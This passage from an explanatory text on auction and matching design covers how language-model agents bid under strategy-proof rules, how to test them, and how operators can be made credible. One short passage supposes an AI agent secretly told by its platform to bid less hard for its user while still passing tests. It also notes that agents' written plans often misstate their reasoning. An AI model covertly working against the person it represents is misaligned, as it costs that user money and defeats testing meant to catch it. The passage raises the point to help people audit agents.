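Some of this increase may have come from a wish to please the experimenter. To test this, Masuda and colleagues gave the same note to people in an auction where the advice is false because winners pay their own bids. Honest bids rose by only 2.5 percentage points there, so they attribute the other 23.8 points of the Vickrey increase to the advice itself.

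The comparison shows that people reject bad advice when winners pay their own bids, where the flaw is easy to see. The 5% fee on the winning bid would be much harder to spot, and the experiment doesn't show whether people would still follow the advice with that fee.

Ana can therefore understand a procedure without knowing how to act in it, and she can act correctly on advice she can't check. The American medical match once introduced a video about its algorithm by mentioning that the underlying research had won a Nobel Prize and telling applicants to rank by their true preferences. That was good advice, but an applicant couldn't have told it apart from the match's earlier, mistaken assurance.

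The short menu description of deferred acceptance is open to the same objection. Like the partial descriptions in Li's first theorem, it leaves out the operator's calculation, though it adds that the calculation ignores the reader's ranking. If that is true, the reader can safely report her true ranking, but she has to trust that it is. To check, she would need the full procedure, which fewer than half of the trained participants could carry out on their first attempt. The full menu description of a second-price auction is only a few sentences long, so its designer doesn't have to choose between a short description and one that bidders can check.

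### Comparing a bid with its neighbours

Zhang's work on neighbouring bids, published in October 2026, offers another way to see that a strategy is safe. One strategy *improves* on another if it is never worse, whatever the other participants do, and sometimes better. A mechanism is *local improvement solvable* if a participant who keeps moving to a neighbouring strategy that improves on her current one always ends at a dominant strategy, wherever she starts.

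The bicycle bell example used whole-dollar bids and no sale on a tie. Under the same rules, if Ana raises her bid for the bicycle from *b* to *b* + 1, her gain changes by 100 − *b* dollars when the highest rival bid is exactly *b*, and stays the same otherwise. She should therefore raise any bid below $100 and lower any bid above $101.

In mechanisms that use ranked lists, two lists are neighbours if they differ by swapping two adjacent entries. Suppose a mechanism is strategy-proof for every possible ranking, and swapping North and South on Hana's list changes her result. Someone whose true ranking is the original list must prefer the original result, and someone whose true ranking is the swapped list must prefer the new one. The lists differ only in the order of North and South, so one result must be North and the other South, and Hana only has to decide which of the two she prefers.

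Zhang shows that the second-price auction and the Vickrey auction for several units pass this test. Serial dictatorship, top trading cycles and deferred acceptance also pass, provided that each possible swap could matter in some situation. For example, if a student knows she will choose second from four options, swaps near the bottom of her list can't matter, and she can get stuck on a bad list that no single swap improves. Sudoku fails because correcting one of two wrong cells still leaves the puzzle unsolved.

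The test is more useful for finding the right move than for checking the operator's claims. In the auction and serial dictatorship, the effect of a small change follows directly from the rules, but in deferred acceptance, Hana can rely on the argument about swaps only if she already accepts that the mechanism is strategy-proof. Zhang also doubts that wording alone prompts people to make these comparisons, and recommends replaying sealed bids on a clock, as in Berlin.

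### Writing and testing a rule sheet

A rule sheet for Ana's auction, including Ben's minimum, could read: "Your price is the highest bid from the other buyers' agents, or $60 if that is higher. Your agent's bid can't change your price. If your agent bids more than your price, you buy the bicycle at that price. Otherwise you pay nothing." The same steps work for other mechanisms.

1. Write down what the reader can get and at what price before mentioning her own report, and include every fee. If the price can't be stated without her bid, don't claim that honest bidding is safe.
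2. Give the reason for honesty and the advice in separate sentences, so that the reader can see whether one follows from the other.
3. If the calculation is long, put the short menu description first and attach the full procedure for an expert to check. The reader then relies on the expert and not only on the platform.
4. Ask new readers what would have happened with a different bid. If Ana's agent bid $100 and she paid $85, what would she have paid with a bid of $95? If it lost with $100, could a bid of $110 have left her better off? (The answers are $85 and no.) Also ask whether her instruction should depend on the number of rivals, and report the scores on such practical questions separately.
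5. Measure play with known values before asking those questions, or in a different group. Gonczarowski and colleagues cite a 2024 auction experiment in which a quiz about how to maximise earnings substantially increased honest play by itself.
6. Give another group a sheet with a hidden flaw, such as the 5% fee, and the same advice. Tell both groups that the advice may be false. If they follow it equally often, the readers are trusting the sheet without checking it.
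7. Allow only as much time as customers will really spend. In the deferred acceptance experiment, the typical session with the short menu description lasted 40 minutes, training included. If agents will read the sheet too, test them separately, since a wording that helps people may not help a language model.

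## Testing whether AI agents follow the safe strategy

A platform can test an AI agent far more thoroughly than it can test a person. It can set how much the item is worth to the agent, run the auction hundreds of times, then change one sentence of the rules and run it again. Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) did this in *Engineering Simplicity* with four language models: Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o and Gemma 3 27B. They chose these models, which were already old, because the models could follow the tasks but still made enough mistakes for a change of format to matter.

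### Sealed bids against a clock

Three agents took part in each auction, with private values drawn at random from $0 to $49. They either submitted sealed second-price bids or faced a price clock that rose in 50-cent steps, choosing at each price whether to stay. In the clock auction, agents couldn't see when rivals left. The table gives the average difference between an agent's bid or exit price and its value.

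| Model | Sealed bid | Clock |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −$0.50 | −$0.10 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −$1.60 | −$1.20 |
| GPT-4o | −$3.30 | −$0.50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −$5.30 | −$0.30 |

The agents bid too low on average, whereas people in second-price auctions mostly bid too high. Some sealed bids differed from the agent's value by $10 to $20, but these large errors mostly disappeared in the clock auction.

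The agents had many more chances to make a mistake in the clock auction, but losing agents dropped out within $0.33 to $1.16 of their value on average, depending on the model, and no agent stayed in much past its value.

People in the Berlin experiment also improved when they only watched a clock replay their sealed bids. The nearest equivalent for agents is a text that describes the sealed auction as a clock. In the experiments by Zhu and colleagues, this text made Gemma's bids much better and Gemini's much worse. Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* that such a text helped GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku but not Gemini 2.0 Flash. A real clock, with a decision at each price, helped all four models.

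### Why the school rankings don't settle the matter

Zhu and colleagues also had agents act as students applying to schools under deferred acceptance, with four students and four one-seat schools. The agents either ranked all the schools or answered questions such as whether a given school was their favourite among those remaining. An agent that answered yes to that question got the place immediately. Deferred acceptance usually has no obviously strategy-proof version, but one exists for the priorities in this experiment because the same two students ranked in the top two at every school.

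In the full rankings, Claude put 6% of school pairs in the wrong order, Gemini 8%, GPT-4o 1% and Gemma 3%. The rankings recorded from the step-by-step version contained no errors, partly because of how the software counted them. If an agent got a place with its first yes, it never ranked one school against another, and the software scored that as zero errors.

Suppose Hana prefers North, then South, East and West, and her agent swaps the first two. In a full ranking, one of the six pairs is in the wrong order, an error of 17%. In the step-by-step version, the agent says no to North and then yes to South, so both answers are wrong. But the recorded ranking contains only South, so it shows no error.

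The experimenters therefore used the logs to score each decision. Claude was wrong in 16 of 194 decisions and Gemma in 3 of 210, while Gemini made no mistakes in 179 and GPT-4o made none in 188. In 13 of its 16 errors, Claude turned down its favourite school. Claude's error rate of 8.2% of decisions can't be compared with 6% of pairs, so the experiment doesn't show whether the questions reduced mistakes. To find out, one could count how often each format gave all four students the places that honest play would have given them.

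### Adding a few sentences to the rules

The experimenters then kept the sealed auction and changed only the accompanying text. One addition, the *payoff tree*, described two paths: if your bid is the highest, you win and pay the second-highest bid, and if it is lower, you lose and pay nothing. It also included the point that your bid determines whether you win, not how much you pay. A shorter *safety statement* included only this last point.

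Each agent also wrote a short plan before bidding, and the experimenters counted how many plans contained the kind of language each text was meant to encourage. The table pools results from the four models. The error is the average absolute difference between bid and value.

| Text | Average error, without and with the text | Language counted | Share of plans, without and with the text |
|---|---|---|---|
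| Payoff tree | $3.20, $1.29 | Mentions the second-highest bid | 33%, 33% |
| Safety statement | $3.20, $1.95 | Says the bid decides who wins, not the price | 0%, 0% |
| "Consider the worst case for each bid" | $3.24, $3.07 | Discusses the worst case | 2%, 43% |
| Menu wording | $3.20, $3.55 | Not comparable | Not comparable |
| "What will the others bid?" | $3.16, $3.93 | Discusses opponents | 28%, 43% |
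| "What do the others think you will do?" | $3.16, $3.87 | Discusses opponents | 28%, 51% |
| Instruction to be averse to risk | $3.20, $4.71 | Discusses risk | 29%, 99% |

The payoff tree and the safety statement reduced the error for all four models. Each effect is statistically significant on its own but narrowly misses the usual threshold after a correction for all twenty texts in the experiment. In the school problem, a similar payoff tree reduced the share of wrongly ordered pairs from 4.2% to 1.7%, and a similar statement that rejections "only redirect, never eliminate" reduced it to 0.2%.

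Prompts that asked for more thought without giving a useful fact did worse. The worst-case prompt had no detectable effect overall, because Claude and Gemma improved while Gemini and GPT-4o got worse. Asking agents what their rivals would bid increased the error for all four models. In the school problem, asking agents to think one rejection ahead raised the share of wrong pairs from 4.2% to 7.8%, and asking what others expected of them raised it to 9.1%.

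One prompt about rivals did help. When agents were told that all bidders were rational and were asked whether there was a strategy they would all settle on, the average error fell from $3.16 to $2.13. Unlike the other prompts, this one suggests that the right bid doesn't depend on forecasting what rivals will do.

The menu wording, which tells a bidder that the highest rival bid sets their price, had no detectable effect on these models. It hadn't helped people bid in second-price auctions either.

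### A plan can match the bid and still be wrong

None of the main texts improved both the bids and the plans. The safety statement improved the bids, but none of the 600 plans written after it repeated its point. The worst-case prompt produced plans full of careful-sounding analysis but did not change the bids.

Keyword counts are a crude measure of understanding, so Zhu and colleagues also had another language model read 2,573 plans without seeing the bids. It found that only 2.7% of the plans from these four models explained why honest bidding is safe. These results show only what the models wrote, not what they computed internally.

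When a plan named an amount, the bid was almost always close to it, with correlations of 0.97 to 0.99. In one auction, GPT-4o had a value of $34, planned to bid just below it to maximise its profit, and bid $33.90. Bidding below value was the most common kind of plan. This makes sense only in a first-price auction, but GPT-4o planned to do it in 66% of first-price auctions, 68% of second-price auctions and 60% of third-price auctions.

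If Ana checks only that her agent's plan agrees with its bid, she will approve most of these mistakes. She also can't assume a bid is bad because its explanation is poor. In the clock auction, Claude's exits were off by an average of $0.27 when its plan said to stay until the price reached its value, and by $0.43 when it didn't, so it left close to the right price in both cases.

In a second-price auction, she can ignore the agent's explanation and check whether the bid equals her $100 value. A bid of $94 is wrong even if the agent says it was protecting her margin, and muddled reasoning doesn't make a $100 bid wrong. People show a different gap, between what they understand and how they play. The short menu description that Gonczarowski and colleagues tested improved participants' understanding more than their play.

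An agent's written reasoning is more useful where the rules don't supply a correct bid. In *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?*, Khaleti, Tavakoli and colleagues (2026) gave six small models a value, a menu of five or seven possible bids, and the estimated chance of winning with each. Winners paid their own bids, so the best choice was the bid with the highest (chance of winning) × (value − bid). The models often worked out these figures correctly and then chose a worse bid. The wrong choice was often the highest bid on the menu, which costs the bidder money and benefits the seller.

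Khaleti and colleagues wrote a program that flagged a bid when the figures in the model's own reasoning supported a different one. Without the check, the models achieved 42% to 85% of the possible improvement over answering with no reasoning. Replacing the flagged bids with the correct ones raised this to between 84% and 100%. The program uses only the figures in the reasoning, so persuasive wording does not affect the result. It does not check the estimated chances, which Ana would also have to do in a real first-price auction.

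### Models that already bid honestly

Zhu and colleagues repeated the sealed auction with GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The average error was 3 cents, so the payoff tree and the safety statement had nothing left to improve. The model that read the plans classified 45% of them as explaining why honesty is safe. Even these four bidding models are not the strongest of late 2026.

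The menu wording, however, caused large errors in two of the four models. Claude Sonnet 5 went from bidding exactly its value to missing it by $8.70 on average, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's error rose from $0.12 to $2.24. The two GPT models were unaffected. Sonnet 5 had mistaken the auction for a first-price one. In 145 plans, mostly written under this wording, it derived the equilibrium bid for a first-price auction, which is two-thirds of the value when there are three bidders. It would have bid $67 for Ana's bicycle and justified the bid with a proof that is correct only for a first-price auction.

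The rule sheet suggested for Ana's auction uses almost the same words. A platform should therefore test that sheet on agents before giving it to them, or give agents the usual description and keep the menu version for people. A clock auction doesn't remove the problem, since Sonnet 5 dropped out an average of $0.49 from its value under one description of how bidders' values arise and $2.12 under another.

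### Newer models in matching markets

*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.2 with its extended reasoning switched off. Five agents submitted rankings of five partners, in 100 runs of each setting. Every agent knew everyone's preferences, which makes a profitable lie as easy as possible to find.

Under deferred acceptance, 95% of the agents' rankings were honest in the two markets that earlier researchers had also run with people, compared with about 55% of the people's rankings. As a result, deferred acceptance gave a stable matching in at least 86% of runs in every setting. When the agents were paired at random and negotiated in free text, at most 60% of runs in any setting gave a stable matching. Under random serial dictatorship, where participants choose in a random order, 99% to 100% of the agents' rankings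 were honest.

Top trading cycles is also strategy-proof, yet Gemini was honest in only about 70% to 90% of cases. Obviousness can't explain the difference, because all three procedures used ranked lists, and none is obviously strategy-proof in that form. Hoshino and colleagues suggest that the rules of top trading cycles may be too complex for the models, or may lead them to look for tricks that don't exist. GPT-5.2 was less honest when the same problem was presented as a story about job seekers and companies than when the story was about schools or nurseries.

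Many agents did lie about their preferences under the Boston mechanism, and those who did often got a better place than honesty would have given them. This mechanism makes each acceptance final at once, so a student who lists a popular school first and is rejected may find their second choice full. In a more complicated variant of deferred acceptance that can also reward lying, 87% of the agents were honest, and those who lied often ended up worse off.

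Some of the agents named the procedure and its dominant strategy in their reasoning, although the instructions mentioned neither. Both were probably in their training data. This knowledge helps when the platform's rules match the textbook version, but it could mislead an agent if the platform has changed a detail, such as adding a 5% fee on the winner's own bid.

### What a simple format is still good for

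Once agents bid within a few cents of their value in a sealed auction, a platform no longer needs a clock auction to prevent mistakes, although it may still want one for cheap agents that run on weaker models. People still have to see that their agents played correctly, and the choice of rules matters as much for that as it did before.

Under strategy-proof rules, departures from the safe strategy become more informative as agents improve. A bid of $94 from GPT-4o on Ana's behalf would have been an ordinary error. The same bid from a model that nearly always bids its exact value is a sign that the agent misread the rules, had the wrong value or was serving someone else. A first-price auction gives no such signal, however capable the agent is.

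A good test score can't replace this check, because it only shows how the agent bids under test conditions. If the platform that lends Ana her agent has instructed it to compete less hard against a favoured rival, the underlying model may still have a perfect test record.

The clock also still lets Ana check any single decision in the log without the longer argument that a sealed bid requires.

### Should Ana tell her agent the truth?

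All of this assumes that Ana gives her agent her real value. Dube (2026), in *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?*, asks when that is in her interest. Suppose that a value of *t* dollars in her instructions leads the agent to bid π(*t*), that her true value is *v*, and that *U*(*b*) is her expected gain from a bid of *b*. The most she can gain by lying to her agent is

max *U*(π(*t*)) − *U*(π(*v*)),

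where the maximum runs over every value she could state. This is zero exactly when the agent, told the truth, already makes the best bid that any instruction could lead it to make.

If the agent bids the value Ana states, she should be honest in a second-price auction. In a first-price auction she should understate her value, since the agent won't lower the bid for her. But if a cautious agent bids only 90% of the stated value, honesty is no longer best even in a second-price auction. If the item is worth $100 to Ana and she says so, the agent bids $90. To get the $100 bid she wants, she has to state a value of $111.11.

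Dube proves that this is a general problem with limits on agents. If a limit stops an agent from making the best bid when its user is honest, but another instruction can still produce that bid, the user gains by lying. A fixed ceiling of $90 on every bid would remove the reason to lie, but Ana would lose bicycles she could have bought for $95. Dube imposed a cap in tests on models from five providers, and with every model, honest users gained less than they could have.

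An inflated instruction also makes Ana's log misleading, because someone who reads it later will see an instruction of $111.11 and a bid of $100, and may conclude that the agent bid too low. If the developer then removes the 10% reduction, the old instruction will make the agent bid $11.11 too much. An agent that always bids the stated value in a strategy-proof auction avoids both problems.

Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which people instruct or review an AI agent inside a strategy-proof mechanism. One of the closest is *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), in which people chose between lotteries and then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. They also decided whether the agent should use those instructions or their past choices, and guessed how accurate it would be with each. People choosing between lotteries aren't competing against anyone,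 so the experiment can't show whether people recognise when an agent is following the safe strategy.

An auction version would tell participants what the item is worth to them and have them write the agent's instruction. Some participants would see only the agent's bid, some only its plan, and some both, before deciding whether it had bid correctly. This would show whether a fluent plan makes people accept a bad bid. The experimenters would have to count bad instructions separately from bad bids, because an agent that bids $110 as instructed has not made a mistake.

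### A test procedure

A platform can already test the agents themselves. It should give the agent known values across the whole range and run it many times, but repeating an identical prompt adds little. In the experiments by Zhu and colleagues, about 40% of the sealed-bid plans matched another plan by the same model, for the same value and text, word for word. Even with varied prompts, an agent that makes no mistakes in 30 runs could still have a failure rate of almost 10%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 runs without a mistake.

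The test should score bids rather than profits, because most bad bids don't change the result. Suppose an agent with a value of $40 bids $35 against two honest rivals whose values are uniform on $0 to $50. The mistake matters only if the higher rival bid is between $35 and $40, which happens 15% of the time. Underbidding reduces the agent's average gain from $8.53 to $8.17, which could easily be lost in the noise of a short test, while the $5 error in the bid is visible every time.

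No single figure describes the errors well. An agent that always bids $3 too low has the same average deviation as one that bids correctly 97 times in 100 and bids $0 for an item worth $100 the other three times. An agent that bids $3 too high as often as $3 too low has an average deviation of zero. A report should therefore give the share of exact bids, the average size of the errors, their usual direction, and the largest error. To compare auctions with different stakes, Shah and colleagues divide the average error by the average correct bid. By that measure, an average error of $3.20 when correct bids average $24.50 is 13%.

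The platform should run the same test on every model its customers may use, because one model's results are a poor guide to another's. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026), one model bid its exact value in all 30 runs of an auction and another did so only once. Results may not even hold for the same model with a different prompt. Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to overbid in the experiments by Shah and colleagues but bid slightly too low on average in those by Zhu and colleagues.

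Testers should also give each model several wordings of the rules, including the one that customers' agents will read. They should test each model in at least one auction where honest bidding is a mistake, because otherwise an agent that bids its value in every auction will pass without having read the payment rule.

Finally, someone should compare the scores with the raw output. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, the software at first took the wrong number from one model's answers, which made the model look less honest than it was. Khaleti and colleagues found that asking one model for its answer before it had ended its reasoning cut its score from 84% to 42%. A platform that skips this comparison may reject a good agent because its own test is faulty.

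## Making the operator's conduct checkable

Even if Ana's agent passes every test, she still won't know whether the platform applied its own rules. Suppose her agent bids $100 in a sealed second-price auction and the best rival bids $70, but the platform reports a second bid of $99. It then charges her $99, which is $29 too much. Ana can't detect the invented bid from her agent's log, and the rival who bid $70 knows only that they lost.

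*Credible Auctions* (Akbarpour and Li, 2020) quotes a Connecticut auctioneer who admitted charging a trusting elderly customer his full bid on every lot, even where the next bid was much lower. The customer had sent in high bids by post. The paper also cites reports that some online advertising auctions raised the minimum price after receiving bids. *Credible, Truthful, and Two-Round (Optimal) Auctions via Cryptographic Commitments* (Ferreira and Weinberg, 2020) says that a desire for transparency led major advertising exchanges to switch from second-price to first-price auctions.

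### What an operator can fake in other formats

In a first-price auction, Ana pays what her agent bid, so the platform can't raise her price by inventing a second-highest bid. It can only choose whom to sell to, and if it wants the most money, it will choose the highest bidder, as the rules require.

This protection is incomplete if some bidders don't know the minimum price. Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang (2025), in *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions*, study a seller who sets the minimum based on her cost, which only she knows. In their example, scaled up to dollars, two buyers each value an item at $100 or $200 with equal probability. The most profitable minimum is $100 if the item costs the seller nothing and $200 if it costs her $70. With the $100 minimum, a buyer who values the item at $200 bids $166.67.

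A seller with no cost can collect that bid from one buyer and then tell the other that the minimum is $200. Half the time the other buyer pays $200, and otherwise the seller still has the first bid, so she averages $183.33 instead of $166.67. Neither buyer can object, because each has heard a minimum that an honest seller might have set. Buyers who expect this trick bid less, so being able to cheat leaves the seller worse off. Announcing the minimum publicly prevents this.

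In an ascending auction, the platform can still invent rivals, but it doesn't know when Ana's agent will leave. Suppose buyers' values are spread evenly from $0 to $120, the minimum price is $60, and the platform earns a percentage of the sale. The last real rival leaves at $70. If the platform stops there, it sells the bicycle for $70. If it invents another bidder to push the price to $80, it sells only if Ana's value is above $80. Based on what the platform knows, the chance of that is 80%, so the auction would bring in $64 on average. Pushing the price to $99 would bring in about $42 on average. If Ana's agent had instead submitted a sealed bid of $100, the platform could have charged $99 without risking the sale.

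Inventing a rival is unprofitable on average here only because the minimum price is already at its most profitable level. If the minimum were $20 and the last rival left at $30, running the clock up to $60 would succeed two times in three and bring in $40 on average. A public minimum price therefore protects buyers from invented bids as well as Ben from a low price.

The platform also must not know Ana's limit. If the platform supplies her agent, or if she leaves it an instruction to stay in up to $100, it again has the equivalent of her sealed bid and can run the clock up to $99 without risking that she drops out. An agent that runs on her own device, or with a company that has no stake in the sale, is therefore safer for her even if it bids the same way.

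### Promises that one person can check

Li's second theorem concerns an operator that can make a separate promise to each participant but can't commit to a whole set of rules. In the model, the operator contacts participants privately, one at a time. It sends a question with a list of permitted answers, receives an answer, and then either asks someone another question or announces the result.

The operator's promise to Ana may limit only what she can observe. For any breach, there must be at least one way the participants could play that would let her detect it with certainty. Honest play must be her best choice whatever the other participants do, and whatever the operator does within its promise to her. Li proves that an operator can use such promises to deliver exactly the outcomes that obviously strategy-proof mechanisms can deliver.

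The proof builds on the first theorem, about participants who know only part of the rules. If the operator makes a promise that Ana can check, it can still run any mechanism that fits her partial description, so honesty has to be a dominant strategy in all of them. For the clock auction, the platform would promise that her price only goes up, that she can leave at any price and pay nothing, and that if she wins she pays the displayed price. She would notice if the platform broke any of these promises. For the sealed auction, it could promise that she will never pay more than her bid, but that promise also fits a third-price auction, where bidding $100 can be a mistake.

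These promises don't rule out invented rivals. Whether Ana can trust the price therefore depends on what the operator would gain by inventing them.

### Credibility and the trilemma

Akbarpour and Li (the same Li) address that question. A departure from the rules is *safe* for the operator if everything each participant sees has an innocent explanation, meaning it could also have happened if the operator had followed the rules and the participant had faced different rivals. A mechanism is *credible* if no safe departure pays the operator more on average than following the rules.

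In symbols, let *P* be the promised procedure, *D* the operator's actual one, and *v* the list of everyone's values. Let *o*ᵢ(*D*, *v*) be what participant *i* sees. *D* is safe if, for every *i* and every *v*, there are some values *w* of the other participants such that

*o*ᵢ(*D*, *v*) = *o*ᵢ(*P*, (*v*ᵢ, *w*)).

The mechanism is credible if no safe *D* gives the operator a higher expected payoff than *P*. In the overcharging example, *w* contains a rival who values the bicycle at $99.

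Akbarpour and Li prove that an auction that earns the seller as much as possible can have at most two of three desirable properties.

| Format | Everyone bids once | Honest bidding is dominant | Credible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed second-price | Yes | Yes | No |
| First-price | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ascending clock | No | Yes | Yes |

If everyone bids once and bidding honestly is the best strategy whatever the others do, the winner's price can't depend on their own bid, so it has to depend on the others' bids. The operator sees all the bids and can misreport the others to the winner in order to charge more. To remove that temptation from a sealed auction, each bid must have only one price at which it can win, because an operator with two to choose from would always charge the higher one. This leads to the first-price auction, in which the winner pays their own bid.

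An auction that is both strategy-proof and credible has to keep the operator from learning how much a possible winner would pay. The clock auction does this because everyone who might still win gives the same answer, which is to stay in. An earlier draft of *Credible Mechanisms* (Akbarpour and Li, 2018) outlines why the operator then has no profitable way to cheat. Honest bidding remains each bidder's best response to any safe departure, so the operator could announce the departure as its new rules and bidders would act the same. Those rules can't earn more, because the original auction was already the most profitable one.

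Ana can use another result from the draft when she reads a platform's terms. In a credible auction, whenever a bidder might win on her next move without having to act again, she knows exactly what she would pay. Ana knows this at every step of a clock auction, but never in a sealed second-price auction. An auction that fails this test isn't credible, but passing doesn't prove that an auction is credible. For example, a sealed auction in which the second-highest bidder wins and pays their own bid passes, even though the operator would rather sell to the highest bidder.

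The trilemma rests on several assumptions. Bidders know their own values, which are independent, and the operator has the same expectations about each bidder's value. Only the winner pays, and each bidder sees only whether she won and what she paid. The operator speaks to each bidder privately. If all bidders instead announced their bids publicly at the same moment, a second-price auction would also be safe from cheating by the operator. The trilemma also assumes that the operator wants revenue. An operator who wants to help a friend can sell to the friend at a lower bid in a first-price auction, and the highest bidder will assume that someone bid more.

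A publicly posted price escapes the trilemma because the winner's payment never varies. It usually earns the seller less than the best auction would.

Credibility also depends on the operator's estimate of the bidders' values, as the $20 minimum showed. *Protecting Losers Undermines Auction Credibility* (2026) uses a weaker standard that needs no such estimate. A safe departure violates this standard only if it never earns less than honest operation, whatever the bidders' values, and sometimes earns more. Running the clock from $30 to $60 wouldn't violate it, because the operator loses the sale whenever Ana's value is in between. The paper constructs an ascending auction that meets this standard, in which the operator must sell the item and announces the bidding history.

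### Sealed bids with deposits

A clock auction can take many rounds, which is too slow for an advertising auction that has to finish in milliseconds. Ferreira and Weinberg reduce the number of rounds to two with a *cryptographic commitment*, which works like a sealed envelope. A bidder's software computes a code from the bid and a random number. The code reveals nothing about the bid, but the bidder can't later claim that it stood for a different bid.

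1. Each bidder's agent sends the operator the code for its bid.
2. The operator forwards all the codes to all the bidders.
3. Each agent opens its bid by sending the amount and the random number.
4. The operator forwards these too, and every agent recomputes the codes to check that they match.
5. The highest opened bid wins and pays the second-highest, or the minimum price if that is higher.

The platform can no longer invent a $99 bid after seeing Ana's $100, but it can still submit invented bids at the start and decide later which ones to open. Suppose there is one real buyer, whose value is $50 or $100 with equal probability, and the minimum price is $50. An honest platform earns $50. A dishonest one adds an invented bid of $100. If the real bid is $100, it opens the invented bid, lets the real buyer win the tie and collects $100. If the real bid is $50, it leaves the invented bid sealed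 and collects $50, so it earns $75 on average.

Ferreira and Weinberg's auction therefore fines anyone who doesn't open their bid and pays the fine to the winner. With a fine of $50, a platform that leaves its invented bid sealed loses everything it collects from the $50 buyer. If it opens the bid, the invented bidder wins and there is no sale. Either way the platform earns nothing from that buyer, so its average is back to $50. Later versions take the fine from a deposit that every bidder pays in advance.

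The deposit needed depends on how likely very high values are. If they are no more likely than under an exponential distribution (a *monotone hazard rate*), a deposit equal to the most profitable minimum price is enough, however many people bid. With values spread evenly from $0 to $120, that deposit is $60. If nobody's value can exceed a known maximum, a deposit just above that maximum always works. But Ferreira and Weinberg construct a case in which no deposit is large enough. In that case, the chance that a value exceeds *x* dollars is 1/*x*, and the platform can gain by planting enormous bids that it rarely has to pay for.

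Chitra, Ferreira and Kulkarni (2023), in *Credible, Optimal Auctions via Public Broadcast*, found another weakness in letting the operator relay messages. The operator can hide a rival's code from Ana's agent, ask the rival to open first, learn that it bid $85, and only then send Ana's agent the code for an invented bid of $90. In their version, agents post their codes where everyone sees them at once, for example on a public blockchain, and nobody can add a code once opening begins. This makes the auction credible for many distributions of bidders' values in which very high values are fairly common, though not for the most extreme ones.

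*Truthful, Credible, and Optimal Auctions for Matroids via Blockchains and Commitments* (Ganesh and Zhang, 2025) extends the method to several items. An operator with five identical bicycles could then cheat by announcing six and having one of its own fake bids win the sixth. Ganesh and Zhang prove that, with public messages, the same deposits still deter cheating when the possible sets of winners form a *matroid*, meaning that a permitted group of winners can always add some member of any larger permitted group and still be permitted. Identical bicycles sold one per buyer meet this condition. The earlier sale of a bicycle and a child trailer does not, because once the buyer who wants both has won, nothing is left for anyone else. They also show that the method isn't credible for any arrangement outside this class.

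Ana's agent can do the check's arithmetic itself, but she has to trust that the agent's software works, that nobody can break the codes, and that whoever holds the deposits will pay them out. She also depends on someone's estimate of how high bids might go, which determines the deposit. Honest bidding is safe in a slightly weaker sense than in an ordinary second-price auction, because it may not be her best choice if another bidder refuses to open a bid for some odd reason. All the bidders eventually learn every bid, including the winner's.

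Another approach is to remove the operator's motive to cheat. *Credibility Trilemma in Polymatroidal Service Markets* (Lovén, Gujar and colleagues, 2026) extends the trilemma to markets for shared computing capacity, using the example of a personal AI agent buying services in a smart building. The paper proves that, under some further conditions, the operator has no reason to cheat if the payments go to someone else and the operator has no stake in them. Even a small ownership share brings the motive back. The arrangement also doesn't stop a supplier who receives a share of the payments from understating capacity to drive up prices.

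In their simulations, raising prices in this undetectable way gained the operator at most 0.02% of the total value the market created, and inventing bids gained it 0.9% to 2.2%. The services still went to the right agents in both cases, so users lost only money. Ana would hardly notice a loss of that size on a single purchase, but an operator that handles millions of purchases would have a good reason to take the money.

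### Hidden rules with proofs

All these methods assume that the operator publishes its rules. Sellers sometimes want to keep their rules secret, since a minimum price can reveal their costs. Goethe once asked a publisher to make an offer for a poem while Goethe's lawyer held a secret minimum price. The lawyer leaked it, so the publisher could offer exactly that amount.

*Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* (Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski, 2026) retells the story with *zero-knowledge proofs* in place of the lawyer. Such a proof convinces whoever checks it that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. If Ben offers the bicycle at a secret price, the exchange takes three messages.

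1. Ben's software sends Ana's agent a string of numbers that fixes the complete rules without revealing them. It includes a proof that honest play is safe under these rules and that taking part can't leave an honest buyer worse off.
2. Ana's agent decides whether to take part and, if so, reports her value of $100.
3. Ben's software sends the result, with a proof that it follows from the rules fixed in the first message and from her report.

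If the secret price is $80, Ana buys the bicycle and learns the price by paying it. If it is $120, she learns only that it was above $100. The method works for any mechanism and any number of participants, and it can certify other properties, such as the stability of a matching.

Canetti and colleagues guarantee two things. If the announced result doesn't follow from the fixed rules, the check almost certainly fails. And someone comparing two runs with the same reports and results but different rules can do hardly better than chance at guessing which rules belong to which run. Both guarantees assume that certain well-studied mathematical problems are hard and that nobody has enough computing power to solve them anyway. Secure websites rely on similar assumptions.

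Ana can't follow such a proof herself, so she has to trust the software that checks it. Much like the medical applicants who were told to rank truthfully, she learns that honesty is safe but not why. The difference is that her own agent, or an expert she chooses, can check the platform's assurance without the platform's cooperation.

The proof shows only that the result follows from the reports, which may include bids the platform invented. In an auction, the platform would still need deposits or some other safeguard against fake bidders. Fixing the rules before Ana reports her value also does not protect her if the platform already knows that value. A platform that has read the $100 limit in her mandate could fix a secret price of $99 and truthfully prove that it followed its rules.

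### How many people have to compare notes

No participant can detect the frauds described so far alone, but several participants might detect them by comparing what they know. *Credibility in School Choice* (Sirguiado and Xie, 2026) describes Grigoryan and Möller's measure of *auditability*, which is the smallest number of participants whose combined information is enough to detect a deviation. A mechanism is easier to audit when this number is smaller.

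Suppose Ben asks $80 for the bicycle, and the platform tells Ana that the price is $95 and keeps the difference. Ana and Ben can expose this just by comparing figures. If a platform sells to the wrong bidder in a first-price auction, the winner and a loser who bid more can likewise expose it by comparing their bids. The false $99 bid in the second-price auction is much harder to expose, because someone has to show that nobody bid $99. With ten bidders, Ana would need to see the bids of all nine others, and the platform could still claim that there was an eleventh bidder.

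Publishing part of the result can also let participants detect misconduct without having to find one another. Suppose North has one place and gives priority to Hana, then Jon, then Kit. Hana prefers South and gets in there. Jon and Kit apply only to North, and an official gives the place to Kit as a favour. If students see only their own results, Jon will assume that Hana took the place, and Kit will assume that nobody with higher priority wanted it. If the full list is public, Jon will see that someone with lower priority has his place.

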